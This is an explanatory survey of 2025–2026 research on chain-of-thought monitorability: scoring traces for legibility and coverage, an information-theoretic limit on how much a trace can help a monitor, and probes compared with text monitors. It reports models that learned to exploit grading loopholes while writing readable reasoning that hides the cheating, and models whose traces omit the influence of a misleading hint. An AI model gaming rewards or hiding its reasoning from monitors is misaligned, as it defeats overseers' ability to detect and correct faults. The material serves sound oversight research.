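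Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor, either a person or another model, can read this reasoning trace for signs of a fault, such as a plan to cheat on a test. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores for traces, each from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the person who asked the question can follow the trace, and coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

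Their instructions to the language model that does the scoring include several traces for one problem, the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4. The final answer is 5 in each case:

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras's theorem and shows every step | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same reasoning in German | 0 | 4 |
| Says only that it must compute √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
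| Reasons correctly, then rejects the result for 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last trace contradicts the final answer but gets full marks, because a monitor can read the reasoning that leads to 5. A trace also loses no marks if the model explores wrong paths in it. On multiple-choice questions, a trace gets full coverage if the model openly writes that it guessed at random.

Neither score is designed to reward confidence, but they might do so in practice, because a language model assigns them and such judges can react to tone. Emmons and colleagues checked the scoring by encoding traces, replacing words with nonsense and deleting steps, but they did not test the effect of adding or removing hedges.

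On difficult questions they answered correctly, five models' reasoning traces scored between 97% and 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and between 95% and 99.4% for coverage. Emmons and colleagues excluded easy questions because a model may not need its trace to answer them, and wrong answers because those traces can be confused. They say the scores don't test whether a trace is faithful, whether it agrees with the final answer, or whether a model could deliberately hide its reasoning.

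### Readable traces that hide cheating

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, show how much these scores can miss. They trained small Qwen models on three tasks that each had a loophole. In the mathematics task, for example, the grading program accepted any negative number. Some models learned to write sensible working and then give a negative number anyway, even when the training did nothing to discourage reasoning that revealed the exploit.

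The researchers compared three kinds of training. The first rewarded only success at the task. The second also rewarded traces that a monitor judged to be honest. The third added a reward for traces that carried information about the output. Legibility was almost perfect in all nine combinations, at 3.94 or higher, but coverage varied widely:

| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Formal statements |
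|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

In mathematics, the second and third kinds of training gave almost the same legibility and coverage, but the monitor became much less accurate with the second and stayed accurate with the third. A trace can therefore score well on both measures and still mislead a monitor.

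### Four claims about a trace

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers often treat evidence for one property of a trace as evidence for another. They separate four:

| Property | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can an observer see the reasoning? | The trace is available |
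| Faithfulness | Does it reflect the internal computation? | Measuring and altering the model's activations |
| Localizability | Can researchers isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour? | Changing one part of the model and observing the effect |
| Monitorability | Can a monitor detect the behaviour? | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a baseline |

A monitor can catch many more cases of misleading influence if it can read a model's reasoning as well as its answers. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a monitor that reads only final answers would miss 55.4% of the cases where a model's reasoning acknowledges that a misleading hint influenced it. In 11.8% of cases where a hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

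Li and colleagues illustrate their argument with two case studies. In the first, three models looked for security flaws in code. In the main model, DeepSeek-14B, they found an activation direction associated with identifying a flaw. Suppressing it changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while suppressing random directions changed 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the reasoning in the trace is connected to the answer.

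A jury of three language models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. It was right on 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, although calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across all three models being graded, it identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses.

In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a string would make the program reserve too little memory. The explanation was coherent and readable, and the jury unanimously accepted it, but the claim was false because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character.

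In the second case study, the questions came with a false statement that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. In all 22 test cases, a monitor correctly identified whether this statement had changed the model's answer. A simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the test doesn't show that the trace helped. Seven attempts to find the mechanism inside the model failed.

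The case studies support the call for separate evidence, but they don't show a fully faithful trace that nobody can monitor, or an unfaithful one that a monitor can use. The first case has limited evidence of faithfulness, and the second may involve a mechanism that the seven tests couldn't detect. Li and colleagues propose that every claim about oversight state which links between the model, its trace, its output and the monitor researchers have tested and which they have assumed.

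They also warn that a company may remove hedges and self-corrections if it publishes a summary instead of the full trace. The summary would then be easier to read and sound more confident, but a monitor would have less evidence of doubt. They didn't test this.

### How much can a trace reveal?

Anwar and colleagues also analyse mathematically how much a trace can help a monitor. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the trace, $O$ the output, and $Y$ the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether the code cheats. They assume that $Y$ depends only on the prompt and the output. The information that the trace carries about the output, for someone who already knows the prompt, is

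$$I(O;Z \mid X) = H(O \mid X) - H(O \mid X, Z)$$

The first entropy is the uncertainty about the output given only the prompt, and the second is what remains after reading the trace. Entropy can't be negative, so the trace can't carry more information about the output than $H(O \mid X)$. It can't carry more information about $Y$ than it does about the output either, because $Y$ depends on the trace only through the output:

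$$I(Y;Z \mid X) \le I(O;Z \mid X) \le H(O \mid X)$$

Anwar and colleagues define uplift, $\delta$, as the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and trace, minus that of an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. They prove that $\delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$, with information measured in natural units. It follows that

$$\delta \le \sqrt{2\,H(O \mid X)}$$

If the prompt almost completely determines the output, the trace can therefore add very little. The true limit is often much lower than this formula suggests. If the monitor only has to predict which of two outputs the model will give, an ideal monitor without the trace chooses the likelier one, and the trace can help only in the remaining cases:

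| Probability of the likelier output | Entropy | Limit from the formula | True limit on uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.971 bits | none (above 100 points) | 40 points |
| 0.99 | 0.081 bits | 33 points | 1 point |
| 0.999 | 0.011 bits | 13 points | 0.1 points |

Uplift can be low even when oversight is good. In the last row, the ideal monitor is already right 99.9% of the time before it reads the trace.

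$H(O \mid X)$ measures how much a model's output varies when it answers the same prompt many times, with new reasoning each time. It doesn't measure how confident the model would be if it had to answer immediately. A model's confidence before it reasons therefore doesn't show that its trace reveals little, unless the reasoning rarely changes the answer.

Suppose a model can't multiply 17 by 24 without writing out the steps but always reaches 408 when it does. Its immediate answer would be very uncertain, yet $H(O \mid X)$ is zero, so the trace carries no information about the output in this sense. This is an exception to Anwar and colleagues' remark that this information must be positive whenever a task requires a trace. Conversely, a model might be confident in its immediate answer but reach different answers on different runs when it writes out its reasoning.

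The result also depends on how the model samples. At a temperature of zero, a model should give the same trace and output every time it gets the same prompt, so the information is zero for any trace, however clear and detailed.

Traces can help real monitors even when they can't help ideal ones. An ideal monitor knows how likely the model is to give each output to every prompt, but a person reading the multiplication may not know what the model will answer until they see the steps. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that traces may help real monitors by making information easier to extract. They also note that a real monitor may fall short of the ideal because it misreads what the trace implies about the output, or because it understands the output but fails to recognise the fault.

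For long outputs, the entropy limit may be too high to matter. A model that always cheats on a coding test might write the cheating code in thousands of different ways, so $H(O \mid X)$ would be high. But the prompt alone would be enough to know that the code cheats, so the trace would add no information about that.

The analysis also leaves out the reasons for an answer. If a model always rejects a certain loan application, its output has no entropy, but the trace might show that it rejected the application because of the applicant's ethnicity. Regulators and anyone trying to understand the model would want to know this. Anwar and colleagues say that their analysis may not apply when a monitor is looking for such properties of the model's decision process.

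The information reward shows why "low entropy" is too vague a goal. To increase the information in a trace, a model has to make its output predictable to someone who has read the trace, but not to someone who has read only the prompt. If training made the output equally predictable with or without the trace, the trace would add no information about it.

When training rewarded traces that looked honest, this information and the monitor's accuracy fell together in the coding and mathematics tasks, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87. On the formal statements, the correlation was −0.1. These correlations compare two trends over the course of training, so they don't show that one caused the other.

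### Do confident models hide more from a monitor?

No study seems to have directly tested whether a model's confidence affects how well a monitor detects its faults, by changing the confidence while keeping the answers and reasoning the same. The nearest evidence is from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which compares when a model settles on an answer with when its reasoning trace reveals that answer.

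They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in the reasoning. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tried to do the same from the text so far, and could say that there wasn't enough information. The table shows the average difference in how quickly the accuracy of the two methods rose during the trace. A value near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the activations did:

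| Model | Easier questions (MMLU) | Harder questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the easier questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the start, while the monitor could do so only later in the trace. For a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence from the first step, but the trace began with a statement about needing to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

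Much of this extra text wasn't needed to find the answer. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, the model kept 97% of its accuracy on the easier questions, and the text was cut by 68%.

These results fit the idea that a trace is less informative when a model can answer without it, but they don't prove it. The two sets of questions differ in subject and required reasoning as well as in the model's confidence. The monitor's task was also to predict an answer, which is easier than detecting deception, and it could usually do so by the end of the trace. Stating the answer late matters most when someone needs to intervene before the model finishes.

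Boppana and colleagues also compared traces by the probe's confidence, which stayed at 90% or higher throughout 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces on the easier questions. These traces contained 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Signs of doubt in a trace therefore seem to reflect some real uncertainty. But their timing did not consistently match changes in the probe's confidence, so a monitor couldn't rely on them to show when the model changed its answer.

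A model's stated doubt can also be useful to a monitor. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) studied how models respond to information that conflicts with their existing knowledge. When the models were unsure of an answer, their stated confidence helped predict whether they would follow a misleading claim, but the fame of the person or thing in question did not. The paper recommends that monitors pay more attention to confidence and hedges than to a model's arguments.

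Gemini gave the highest possible confidence 91% of the time, so a monitor could learn little from its stated confidence. The paper advises extra scrutiny when a model follows a claim with high confidence, since low confidence would at least show the model's doubt. It also warns that training models to sound well calibrated could make their stated confidence less informative.
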